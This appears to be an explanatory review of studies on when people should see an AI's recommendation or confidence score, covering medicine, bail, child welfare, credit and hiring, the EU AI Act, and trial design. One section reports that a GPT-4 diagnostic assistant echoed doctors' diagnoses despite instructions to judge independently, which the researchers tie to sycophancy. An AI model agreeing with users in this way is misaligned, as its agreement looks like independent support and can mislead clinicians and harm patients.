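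The AI was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. It listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood and gave reasons, but no confidence score. In the first-opinion group, 27 doctors could consult it from the start. In the second-opinion group, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary resources such as medical websites. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, which gave its own analysis and summarized where its answers agreed and disagreed with theirs. The doctors could then revise their answers.

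| | First opinion | Second opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Score before seeing the AI's output | Not recorded | 75% |
| Final score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

Both groups scored clearly higher than doctors did with ordinary resources alone. The three-percentage-point difference between them could be due to chance, as the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points in favour of the second opinion to about 8 in favour of the first. The paper gives two figures for the AI's score on its own, 87% and 90%. When the AI is that accurate, anything that makes doctors keep their own answers is likely to make them less accurate.

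The groups differed most clearly on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these items, which were worth four of the 19 points. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks because this was one of several secondary comparisons, and the test treated each case as independent although each doctor completed about four. The researchers also assigned whole sessions of up to five doctors to one group or the other, which leaves more room for chance differences than assigning doctors one by one.

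Besides order, the groups also differed in their access to the summary of agreements and disagreements. The second-opinion display included it by default, but the first-opinion group had to ask for it. The trial is therefore a fair test of two ways of working with this system, but only a rough test of the effect of judging first.

Unlike the dermatologists, these doctors revised their answers readily. After they saw the second opinion, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A diagnosis supported by reasons may be more persuasive than a position on a slider. It can also remind an internist of a rare disease that they recognize at once as a fit, whereas a rating of "83% malignant" doesn't show a dermatologist anything new in the lesion.

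#### An AI that follows the doctor

While reading the transcripts, Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI didn't seem to follow its instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. Earlier studies of fixed image classifiers could not have revealed this problem with second opinions. The researchers then sampled 29 cases from each group and counted how often the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses.

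When the AI had received the doctor's answers, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases. When it had received only the case, its list contained all three diagnoses from a doctor in the other group 3% of the time. The proposed next steps overlapped completely in 52% of cases when the AI had the doctor's answers and in 24% when it did not.

The researchers describe this as the AI anchoring on the doctor, and relate it to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. They attribute sycophancy to training that rewards answers people like. The analysis was exploratory and the samples were small, but a difference of 14 cases to one is unlikely to be due to chance.

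Some of the overlap could be harmless. The AI listed five diagnoses and the doctor three, so it could repeat all of hers and still add two. But the doctor may mistake the repetition for independent support. In the pathology experiment, the model had not seen the experts' estimates, and experts were more confident when its estimate was close to their own. If an AI has instead copied "no fracture" from the doctor, its agreement adds no new evidence about the wrist.

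A two-step display with a language model therefore has to prevent the doctor's and the model's judgments from influencing each other. The instruction failed here because the text given to the model already contained the doctor's answers. A safer design would send the model only the case, store its answer and reveal it after the doctor has recorded hers. The two opinions could then be compared separately. Everett and colleagues did not test this design, so nobody knows whether a truly independent second opinion would have done better than the first opinion in their trial.

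### Suggestions before the first hypothesis

An older trial supports showing suggestions early. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, start from evidence that physicians form a few hypotheses within seconds of meeting a patient. Those hypotheses determine which questions they ask and how they interpret the answers. Advice shown after a physician has settled on a diagnosis may come too late to change her view of the case.

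In one study, researchers randomly assigned 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England to one of three groups. Each GP diagnosed nine simulated patients online and asked a researcher by telephone for information on symptoms, examinations and tests. The first group had no support. The second saw a list of possible diagnoses after reading the patient's basic details and before asking any questions. The third recorded a diagnosis and then saw a list of the alternatives that the GP's questions had not ruled out. The lists had no confidence scores and showed the diagnoses in random order.

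| Support | Correct diagnoses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 60% to 67% |
| List before gathering information | 69% | 66% to 73% |
| List after a first diagnosis | 65% | 62% to 70% |

The early list improved accuracy compared with no support, while the late list made no clear difference. The paper reports no direct test of early against late, and the four-point gap between them could be due to chance, so these results don't establish that early is better.

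The early list was also unlikely to cause anchoring. It named 17 diagnoses on average, in no particular order, and always included the right one. By contrast, a program that displays "fracture, 87%" singles out one answer and gives GPs a reason to stop looking for others. The trial is therefore good evidence for an early reminder of possible diagnoses, but much weaker evidence about an early recommendation.

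Its argument about timing still applies where a doctor has to gather the evidence herself. The whole wrist is on the screen whether or not the doctor suspects a fracture, so she loses little information by judging first. But a GP who never thinks of ovarian cancer may never ask the question that would reveal it. However, Kostopoulou and colleagues did not find that early suggestions changed how much information GPs requested or how long they took. The suggestions may have improved which questions GPs asked or how they interpreted the answers, but those two measures would not show this.

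In a follow-up, *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (2017), Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues built early suggestions into a working patient-record system, which 34 GPs used in consultations with actors. This was closer to practice, but the study compared early support only with the GPs' usual system, so it also can't show whether it matters if support comes before or after a GP's first judgment.

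### How little comes from live care

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI. Only one, by Cabitza and colleagues in 2023, varied whether participants saw the AI's recommendation before or after making their own assessment, and they performed better when they saw it before. The review left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, which excludes both the veterinary experiment and the one on mammography categories. Its search ended in May 2025, a month before the first- and second-opinion trial appeared.

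Only two of the 45 studies tested the effect of showing the AI's confidence score. In a 2019 study of diagnosing heart attacks from electrocardiograms, the score improved doctors' performance overall, but they did worse when the program appeared highly certain. In the other study, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain. Neither study shows what would happen if the score appeared only after a first judgment.

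Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings. Jackson and colleagues also cite two trials of working systems, one on preventing blood clots in hospitalised children (2023) and one on emergency triage (2025). Clinicians rejected the AI's recommendation when it conflicted with their initial judgment, and patients' outcomes did not change. Clinicians in those hospitals relied on the AI too little, and asking them to record a first judgment would probably not have solved that problem.

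## Tests in courts, child welfare, lending and hiring

Some studies of judges and social workers have tested models on real cases, which few of the medical studies did. But these studies mostly compared decisions made with and without a score, and the score described a person's risk rather than the model's confidence. The two studies that varied whether people made their first judgment before or after seeing the model's output used volunteers and invented cases.

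### Risk scores and confidence scores

A risk score estimates how likely an outcome is, such as a defendant missing a court date, whereas a confidence score estimates how likely the model's own answer is to be correct. If a model estimates a 20% chance of a missed date and so predicts that the defendant will appear, its confidence in that prediction is 80%.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a child-protection tool that scores children from 1 to 20 by how likely the agency is to place them in foster care within two years. The tool gave no yes-or-no prediction, but the last column below shows how confident it could have been in predicting that a child would stay at home. That confidence can be low when the risk score is high.

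| Risk score | Predicted chance of foster care | Confidence in predicting "stays at home" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.5% | Over 99.5% |
| 15 | 14% | 86% |
| 20 | 48% | 52% |

A social worker who reads "20 out of 20" as near-certainty has mistaken a rank for a probability. In the trial, the screen showed both ranks and probabilities, and the workers knew how the two were related, but they seem to have discussed only the ranks.

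Risk scores and confidence scores can both anchor people's judgments. A judge who sees "5 out of 6" before reading the file may start from a high estimate and adjust too little, or may look harder for signs of danger, much as a doctor who sees "fracture, 87%" may look for a dark line. But a low risk score means only that the defendant is probably safe to release, while a low confidence score gives the doctor a reason to rely less on the program. Studies of risk scores can therefore show how much a number influences people, but they are weaker evidence on whether people can use a score to spot the model's mistakes.

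It is also harder to say how much a risk score should change someone's judgment. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that such a score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, not how intervening would change it. For example, two defendants might each have a 40% chance of a new arrest if released without bail, but cash bail would cut one's risk to 10% and leave the other's unchanged. A judge who treats them differently despite their equal scores may be using the scores correctly.

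De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish diagnosis from prognosis. A wrist is either broken or intact when the doctor looks at it, but a defendant's future conduct is uncertain for both people and models, so a missed court date doesn't prove that a 20% risk estimate was wrong. They note that research on over-reliance has mostly used diagnostic tasks, while research on people's reluctance to use models has mostly used forecasts.

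### Judges with and without a risk score

Judges in dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk tool, when deciding soon after an arrest whether to release a defendant. The PSA rates the risks of missing court and of a new crime from 1 to 6, and adds a flag for violent crime. A local formula turns these ratings into a bail recommendation, but the judge sees no confidence score.

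*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. A court employee numbered the cases in sequence, and the judge received a printout only for even-numbered cases. The printout showed the ratings, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. In the first 1,891 cases, the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

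Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and found that the judge did follow the recommendation somewhat more often. Imai and colleagues (2026) report a second trial in four Utah counties, with about 5,000 cases in each group. The table uses the published counts and shares from both trials.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
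|---|---|---|
| Dane County: decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Dane County: judge required no cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Utah: decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Utah: judge required no cash bail | 18.3% | 23.6% |

Judges' agreement with the PSA rose by about six percentage points in both Dane County and Utah. If the PSA never led judges to disagree with it when they would otherwise have agreed, it changed the decision in roughly one in five of the Dane County cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed, and in about one in ten of such cases in Utah. In Dane County, the changes towards cash bail and away from it cancelled out. The Utah judges were much harsher than the PSA recommended, so following it more often made them more lenient.

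These changes don't show anchoring. A judge who learns something useful from a risk score should sometimes decide differently, and the Dane County printout also included a criminal history. Neither trial had judges record a first judgment or varied when they saw the PSA. In Utah, judges decided without a hearing, from a paper file that included the PSA.

#### Did the judge's decisions improve?

The judge in Dane County could err by releasing without cash bail someone who went on to commit a crime, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Researchers can count only the first kind of mistake, because nobody can observe what a defendant would have done under a decision the judge didn't make.

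Ben-Michael and colleagues show that researchers can still use a randomised trial to tell whether the total number of mistakes changed. Because the groups were chosen at random, about the same share of each would have stayed out of trouble if released without cash bail. The judge either released these defendants without cash bail, in which case researchers can count them, or required it needlessly. If the PSA led the judge to release more of them, it must have reduced needless cash bail by the same amount.

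The counts for new crimes in the 2020 paper illustrate the method.

| Share of all defendants in the group | Without the PSA | With the PSA | Change in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail and committed a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% | About 1.1 points fewer mistaken releases |
| Released without cash bail and committed no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% | About 0.7 points fewer needless demands for cash |

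The PSA therefore seems to have reduced mistakes by just under two percentage points, but by a rough calculation the 95% confidence interval runs from about nine points fewer mistakes to more than five points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement. They found that following the PSA every time would have produced worse decisions than the judge made, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. The trial is also a narrow test of how judges behave because, as Grimon and Mills point out, it involved only one judge.

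### A simulated court that varied the order

In Catalonia, prison officials use a program called RisCanvi to rate how likely inmates are to reoffend. They see its rating first and then confirm or change it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, cite reports that officials disagree with the program only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures suggest that officials defer too much, but they don't prove it, because a high-risk rating would still be informative if, for example, only 5% of the other inmates reoffended.

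Agudo and colleagues tested whether judging first would reduce such deference. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. None of the participants were recruited for legal expertise. A simulated AI rated the probability of guilt as "high" or "low", and this verbal score also served as its verdict. The AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

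One group recorded a judgment, then saw the AI's rating and could confirm or change their judgment. The other group responded to the AI's rating first, then recorded a judgment with the rating off the screen. Both groups judged the probability of guilt as high, medium or low.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: correct with the rating off the screen | 66% | 37% |
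| AI wrong: correct with the rating on the screen | 43% | 34% |
| AI right: correct in both cases with the rating off the screen | 35% | 63% |

The first row, which the paper's abstract emphasises, compares people who had already seen the AI's wrong rating with people who hadn't. It therefore shows the effect of seeing the rating at all, as a trial with an unaided group would, and isn't strong support for judging first. The effect of order appears in the final answers, which were correct 43% of the time in the group that judged first and 37% in the group that saw the rating first. That difference could easily be due to chance.

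Recording a correct judgment first gave people little protection from the AI's error. In the group that judged first, accuracy fell from 66% to 43% once the wrong rating appeared. Only ten of the 74 people in that group ended with the AI's answer, while 32 chose "medium", which the researchers counted as incorrect. In the other group, 15 of 76 followed the AI and 35 chose "medium". Most of the loss in accuracy came from people moving partway toward the AI's rating, which may have been reasonable when an AI that had been right twice contradicted the witnesses.

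The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. People now gave the probability of guilt as a number from 0 to 100, with the AI's rating off the screen. Seeing a wrong rating moved their judgments toward it by about ten points. When the witnesses pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who hadn't yet seen its rating gave an average of 18, compared with 28 for those who had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 80 and 71.

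Again, the order made no clear difference once both groups had seen the AI's rating. With the rating on the screen, 31% of those who judged first were right about all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 30% of those who saw the rating first. Agudo and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the cases the AI got right, so the effect on overall accuracy is unknown. They still think people should judge first, with the AI as a second opinion, but they want another person or a committee to resolve disagreements.

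### When the screen showed the wrong score

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk tool for the call workers who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The screen showed a risk score from 1 to 20 but not the model's confidence in it. If the score for the risk of removal from home reached 18, the screen marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

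Because of a technical fault, the tool treated some facts about families as zero, so workers saw some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions on 11,802 referrals. Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked only because of the fault.

Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often justified, since after an investigation the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

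Call workers could catch these errors because they had heard the allegation and could look up the family's records, which the fault had not changed. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that workers trained after it was introduced might not do as well.

The fault shows that workers did not simply defer to the screen, but not how much a wrong score influenced them. Families whose scores were too low had more worrying histories than those scores indicated, so workers might have investigated them at an even higher rate if they had seen the correct scores. A clean test would require showing workers the right score for some of these families and the wrong one for others, which would be unethical.

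Another comparison suggests that the displayed score had little influence. Workers investigated families who should have had the mandatory mark at about the same rate whatever score they saw. Yet the investigation rate for such families rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. Workers may have begun to pay more attention to family histories, which could explain the increase even if the displayed score made no difference. Or the fault may have mostly affected cases that they would have investigated anyway.

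Workers had the information from the call and could see the score before they made their decision, but the study doesn't report whether they had formed a view before seeing it. It compares right scores with wrong ones, and decisions made before the tool was introduced with those made after. It doesn't vary whether workers saw the score before or after their first judgment of a case, so it doesn't help settle whether that order affects anchoring.

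### A score between the allegation and the discussion

In the child-protection trial by Grimon and Mills, teams of about five social workers in a large Colorado county met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. They first heard the full allegation read aloud. Before anyone had to commit to an answer, a team member, usually the supervisor, looked up each child's risk score. The team then discussed the case until everyone agreed.

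The trial varied only whether the score was available, which was decided at random for each household. It included 4,681 children and ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Nobody recorded a first judgment, so this was not a two-step display. Some team members may have made up their minds while listening to the allegation, but the trial didn't measure that.

Children whose cases came with a score had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries. Grimon and Mills put the reduction at 29% in another version of the paper's abstract, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A broader index of hospital visits associated with abuse and neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

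Teams with the score achieved this by investigating more of the children who later turned out to have suffered harm and fewer of those in better health. The share of families they investigated stayed about the same. If the teams had simply anchored on the score, investigations of high-scoring children should have increased, but they did not.

Grimon and Mills think that the score helped because it summarised a family's history but not the new allegation. The teams' notes suggest that workers with the score paid more attention to what had changed in the family. These workers may also have asked whether an investigation would help, not just how high the risk was. The 2026 paper on judges makes the same distinction.

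*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes another randomised trial, in which high scores had a more direct effect. In Northampton County, supervisors received a risk score with the usual records for some of 4,752 child referrals. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. Both trials suggest that a score available before the decision can help social workers, but neither shows whether it would have helped more or less if shown after a first judgment.

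### Credit ratings over repeated sessions

*When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which participants always estimated a company's credit rating before seeing an AI's suggested rating, and could then adjust their own. People were more likely to adjust when the AI's rating was far from theirs, but their final answers stayed close to their first estimates. Other advice experiments show the same anchoring on one's own judgment.

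The researchers later extended this work to six studies, summarised in *The Confidence Equation* (Journal of Management Studies). Participants completed 30 rounds over three sessions and learned how accurate they and the AI had been. Their first estimates moved closer to the AI's ratings from session to session, and their accuracy improved. People who moved further towards the AI's rating made smaller errors, so most participants probably relied on it too little.

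If experience with a model changes people's first estimates, those estimates may gradually become less independent of the model in a two-step display. A credit analyst who has learned to think like the model will make more of the same mistakes, and her first judgment will catch fewer of the model's errors. The summary doesn't establish that experience with the model changed people's estimates, because practice alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose a company's correct rating is 60 and the AI suggests 62. An analyst whose estimates improve from 40 to 55 through feedback moves closer to the AI's answer even if she has learned nothing from it. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need a group that received the same feedback without the AI's ratings.

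Some participants also saw the company's rating from the previous year, a second possible anchor. The 2022 paper found that these participants relied less on their own first estimates. The later summary adds that they were much more likely to follow the AI when its suggestion was close to the previous year's rating, and tended to return to their own judgment when the two differed. If the AI had used the earlier rating to produce its own, agreement between them would be little evidence that the AI's rating was right.

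None of these studies compared judging before seeing the AI's rating with judging after seeing it. The AI gave a recommended rating with no confidence score, unlike in the 2025 experiment with loan specialists, which used probabilities and coarse messages.

### Ranking job applicants

Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, varied the order. They asked 122 people, most of them students, to act as hiring managers for a telecommunications company. In each of five rounds, participants could listen to introductions of about a minute from each of six applicants, and then chose one to hire.

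One group received an automated ranking before listening. A second group listened and made an initial choice, then saw the ranking and could change that choice. A third received no ranking. The ranking put two applicants in category A for high job fit, two in B and two in C. It did not show how confident the system was in these ratings.

People who saw the ranking only after an initial choice were more satisfied with their decisions than the other two groups, and their belief in their ability to select staff grew faster. The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, found the program less useful when they judged first and felt that it slowed them down. Hiring managers may be more willing to use a system that lets them form their own opinion first, but their satisfaction doesn't show that they chose better.

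The experiment could show little about accuracy because the ranking was always right. Anyone who followed it without listening to any applicants would have chosen perfectly, so the researchers couldn't observe over-reliance or test whether judging first reduced it. In the first three rounds, people with a ranking may have chosen better than those without one, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). From the fourth round, nearly everyone chose an A applicant.

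The next table separates the studies that varied whether people saw a model's output before or after their first judgment from those that varied only whether people saw the output at all. None of the studies displayed a separate confidence score.

| Study | Model output | When people saw it | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues, Dane County and Utah | Risk ratings and a recommendation | With the case information, before deciding | Presence |
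| Agudo and colleagues | Verbal rating of guilt | Before or after a first judgment | Order |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Numerical risk score, sometimes with a "mandatory" mark | Before deciding; no first judgment reported | Before and after introduction; right and wrong scores |
| Grimon and Mills | Numerical risk score | After hearing the allegation, before the discussion | Presence |
| *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* | Risk score | With the case records | Presence |
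| Lee and colleagues | Recommended credit rating | After a first judgment | Experience and a second anchor |
| Langer and colleagues | Ranking by letter | Before listening or after a first choice | Order and presence |

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many tools for hiring, judging individuals' creditworthiness and assisting courts. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much.

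Article 14 doesn't require users to record a first judgment, and it doesn't require a system to show a confidence score or to delay one. A provider could therefore choose either a one-step or a two-step display, provided that people could oversee the system effectively. Awareness of the bias may not be enough to prevent it. In the 2017 experiments by Schultze and colleagues, people moved towards advice even after learning that it was useless.

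The article comes closest to requiring independent judgment in its rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The two people check independently of each other, but both may see the system's match before they start.

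Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed it, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring and courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety rules.

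## How to test the order of display

Neither the law nor published experiments settle which order suits a particular group of users, so an organisation has to test its own staff. Results from other people may not apply to them. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used lay users or crowd workers, and that 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. The procedure below is for a hospital testing its wrist program on stored X-rays with known answers before doctors use it on patients.

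### The six arms

A full experiment randomly assigns doctors to six groups, which differ in what appears with the X-ray and what appears only after the doctor has recorded an answer.

| Arm | Shown with the X-ray | Shown after a recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | Nothing |
| Both at once | Recommendation and score | Nothing |
| Both delayed | Nothing | Recommendation and score |
| Score delayed | Recommendation | Score |
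| Recommendation at once | Recommendation | Nothing |
| Recommendation delayed | Nothing | Recommendation |

Each question needs a different pair of arms.

| Question | Arms to compare |
|---|---|
| Does the program help at all? | No AI with any other arm |
| Should doctors judge before seeing any output? | Both at once, both delayed |
| Does the order matter when there is no score? | Recommendation at once, recommendation delayed |
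| Does it help to delay only the score? | Both at once, score delayed |
| Does an immediate score help? | Both at once, recommendation at once |
| Does a score help after a first judgment? | Both delayed, recommendation delayed |

The first three arms are enough for a hospital that only has to choose between a one-step and a two-step display. A researcher who wants to know whether people anchor on the score itself needs the "score delayed" arm, which no published experiment seems to have included.

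*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) reports an experiment with three of these arms: no AI, a prediction alone, and a prediction with an estimate of the model's uncertainty. The prediction raised accuracy a lot, and adding the uncertainty estimate raised it a little more (p = 0.049). Judging by the test statistics, the second gain was about a quarter of the first. An experiment just large enough to detect the benefit of a prediction will therefore probably be too small to detect the added benefit of an uncertainty estimate, let alone the effect of when it is shown.

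The "no AI" arm also shows whether first judgments in the delayed arms are what doctors would have decided alone, since knowing that an AI is available can change how people answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports two experiments in which people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time, while people who could ask an AI for advice rarely declined. If first judgments in the "both delayed" arm are less accurate than answers in the "no AI" arm, doctors may be saving their effort for the second step.

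### Equal information and time

Doctors in the "both at once", "both delayed" and "score delayed" arms have all seen the same output by the time they give a final answer, so differences between the arms come from the order. This holds only if each X-ray has the same stored recommendation and score in every arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines that nobody has yet tested in practice, recommends keeping the same model version throughout the study for a similar reason.

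Time is harder to equalise. The FDA warns that when doctors read an image alone and then again with a program's marks, the extra time may explain some of the improvement. Longer viewing also changed people's answers in Rastogi and colleagues' student task. One solution is to set a single time limit for the whole case. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants had 60 seconds in total to estimate the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21, read a recommendation without a numerical score, and revise their estimate.

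The hospital could give every doctor exactly 60 seconds with each wrist image and reveal any delayed output after 30. Doctors in the "both at once" arm would still see the output for twice as long as those in the "both delayed" arm, and no design can remove that difference without shortening someone's time with the image. The hospital should also run a version without time limits, because any extra time the two-step display takes would be a drawback in daily work.

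The arms also differ in how many times doctors answer. A doctor who answers twice may reconsider even if nothing new appears. To measure this effect, a researcher could add a small group that sees both pieces of output at once, records an answer after 30 seconds and confirms or changes it at the end.

The test would be more useful if it also asked doctors how confident they are in each answer. The students in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* became more accurate after seeing the model's prediction but not after seeing its explanation, while their confidence rose only after the explanation. Showing the model's confidence after a doctor's first judgment could similarly make doctors surer of their answers without improving them.

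### Choosing the cases

If the program is right on 90% of wrists, a random set of 40 contains about four of its mistakes, too few to measure over-reliance. The hospital therefore has to include more mistakes, some with high scores and some with low ones. It should draw them from a pool of perhaps 60 and give each doctor a different selection, so that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual images.

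A pilot in which doctors work without AI can show whether they get some cases right that the program gets wrong, and vice versa. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* recommends checking how much the doctors' and the program's mistakes overlap, as well as overall accuracy, because the order of display can do little to improve decisions on cases that both get wrong.

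Oversampling mistakes distorts overall accuracy and can even reverse the result. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| Program's answer and score | Cases per doctor in the test | Cases per 1,000 in practice | Correct, one-step | Correct, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, high score | 20 | 800 | 98% | 95% |
| Right, low score | 8 | 100 | 80% | 75% |
| Wrong, high score | 6 | 40 | 30% | 50% |
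| Wrong, low score | 6 | 60 | 50% | 60% |

In the test, doctors are right on 77.0% of wrists with the one-step display and 79.0% with the two-step display. In practice, where the program makes far fewer mistakes, they would be right on 90.6% with the one-step display and 89.1% with the two-step display. The hospital should therefore calculate accuracy separately for each row and weight the rows by how common they are in its own patients.

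Researchers studying rare diseases already include extra cases and then reweight the results. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested how radiologists respond to boxes drawn on mammograms by an AI or a colleague, without a confidence score. The 220 women in the study had 95 cancers, far more than in ordinary screening. To estimate results for a population in which 0.6% of breasts have cancer, the researchers gave each healthy breast about 46 times the weight of each cancerous one.

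Weighting can't correct for changes in behaviour. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* describes two studies of chest X-rays by Reed and colleagues, in which radiologists viewed normal images for an average of 8 to 10 seconds when told that 30% of the set was abnormal, and 17 to 18 seconds when told 73%. Similarly, doctors who notice a program making many errors may start to distrust it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) preregistered the hypothesis that people would use an AI less after seeing more of its errors.

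Extra mistakes also make the score less well calibrated. In the example, the program is right on 95% of high-score wrists in practice but on only 77% of those in the test. Readers are less likely to notice this if they get no feedback during the test. Researchers differ on whether to tell readers what the set contains. The 2026 study *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* told readers that about half the lesions were malignant, while the 2025 study of brain aneurysms didn't tell them the proportions.

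The FDA advises against choosing cases by how the program performed on them, which is sound advice for estimating how much a program helps in practice. The 2026 stroke study *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* matched the AI's accuracy in the test set to its accuracy in the full set of patients. A hospital could do the same with a second, ordinary set of wrist cases, to check whether doctors behave as they did in the set with extra mistakes.

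### How many people

Suppose the hospital wants to be able to detect a difference like the one in the veterinary study, in which radiologists identified 71% of flagged findings with the one-step display and 65% with the two-step display. It accepts a 5% risk of a false positive if there is no real difference, and wants an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real one of this size. The number of independent judgments needed in each arm is:

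(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.71 × 0.29 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.71 − 0.65)² = 7.84 × 0.4334 / 0.0036 ≈ 944

A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. The 0.84 is the extra margin needed for a real difference to pass this test 80% of the time. The two products measure how much yes-or-no answers vary when 71% or 65% of them are "yes". Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a three-point difference instead of a six-point one takes about four times as many judgments.

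Forty judgments by one doctor are not independent, since some doctors follow the program more than others. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation that comes from such differences between people. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + correlation × (judgments per person − 1)

With a correlation of 0.05 and 40 judgments per doctor, the design effect is 1 + 0.05 × 39 = 2.95. Each arm therefore needs 944 × 2.95, or about 2,785 judgments. At 40 judgments per doctor, the hospital needs 70 doctors per arm, or 420 for all six arms.

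The correlation is a guess until a pilot has measured it, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Intraclass correlation | Doctors per arm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 70 |
| 0.10 | 116 |
| 0.20 | 208 |
| 0.40 | 392 |

A correlation of 0.05 may be too low. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations between 0 and 0.20, and *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) planned for 0.1 to 0.4. The sepsis study could plan for values that high because each clinician judged only four cases, which keeps the design effect small.

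Adding cases per person does little to reduce the number of people a study needs. At a correlation of 0.05, raising the cases per doctor from 40 to 100 reduces the doctors needed only from 70 to 57, and no number of cases would bring that below 48. Even a tiny correlation matters when each person makes many judgments, as the veterinary radiologists did, with 1,320 findings each. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that with a correlation of 0.01 and 1,000 observations per group, the true standard error is 3.3 times the one from a simple analysis.

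Three choices can raise the requirement further:

- If the outcome is over-reliance, only the program's mistakes count. With 12 mistakes per doctor, detecting 71% against 65% takes 122 doctors per arm.
- If the hospital tests three main comparisons, it can divide the 5% by three to limit false positives, as *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) did. It then needs 93 doctors per arm. The guidelines for AI trials recommend a threshold of 0.5% for new claims, which takes 119.
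- To test whether order matters more with a score than without one, a researcher compares two differences. Detecting a six-point gap between them takes twice as many doctors in each of the four arms.

Few hospitals have enough doctors to test each display on a separate group. If each doctor instead reads 20 wrist images with one display and 20 with the other, stable differences between doctors cancel out, and about 45 doctors are enough to compare two displays. This assumes that the display affects all doctors alike and that habits learned with one display don't carry over to the other. But a doctor who has just judged 20 images on her own may keep forming her own judgment first, even when the model's output is already on the screen. If doctors read the same images twice, the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that they forget the images.

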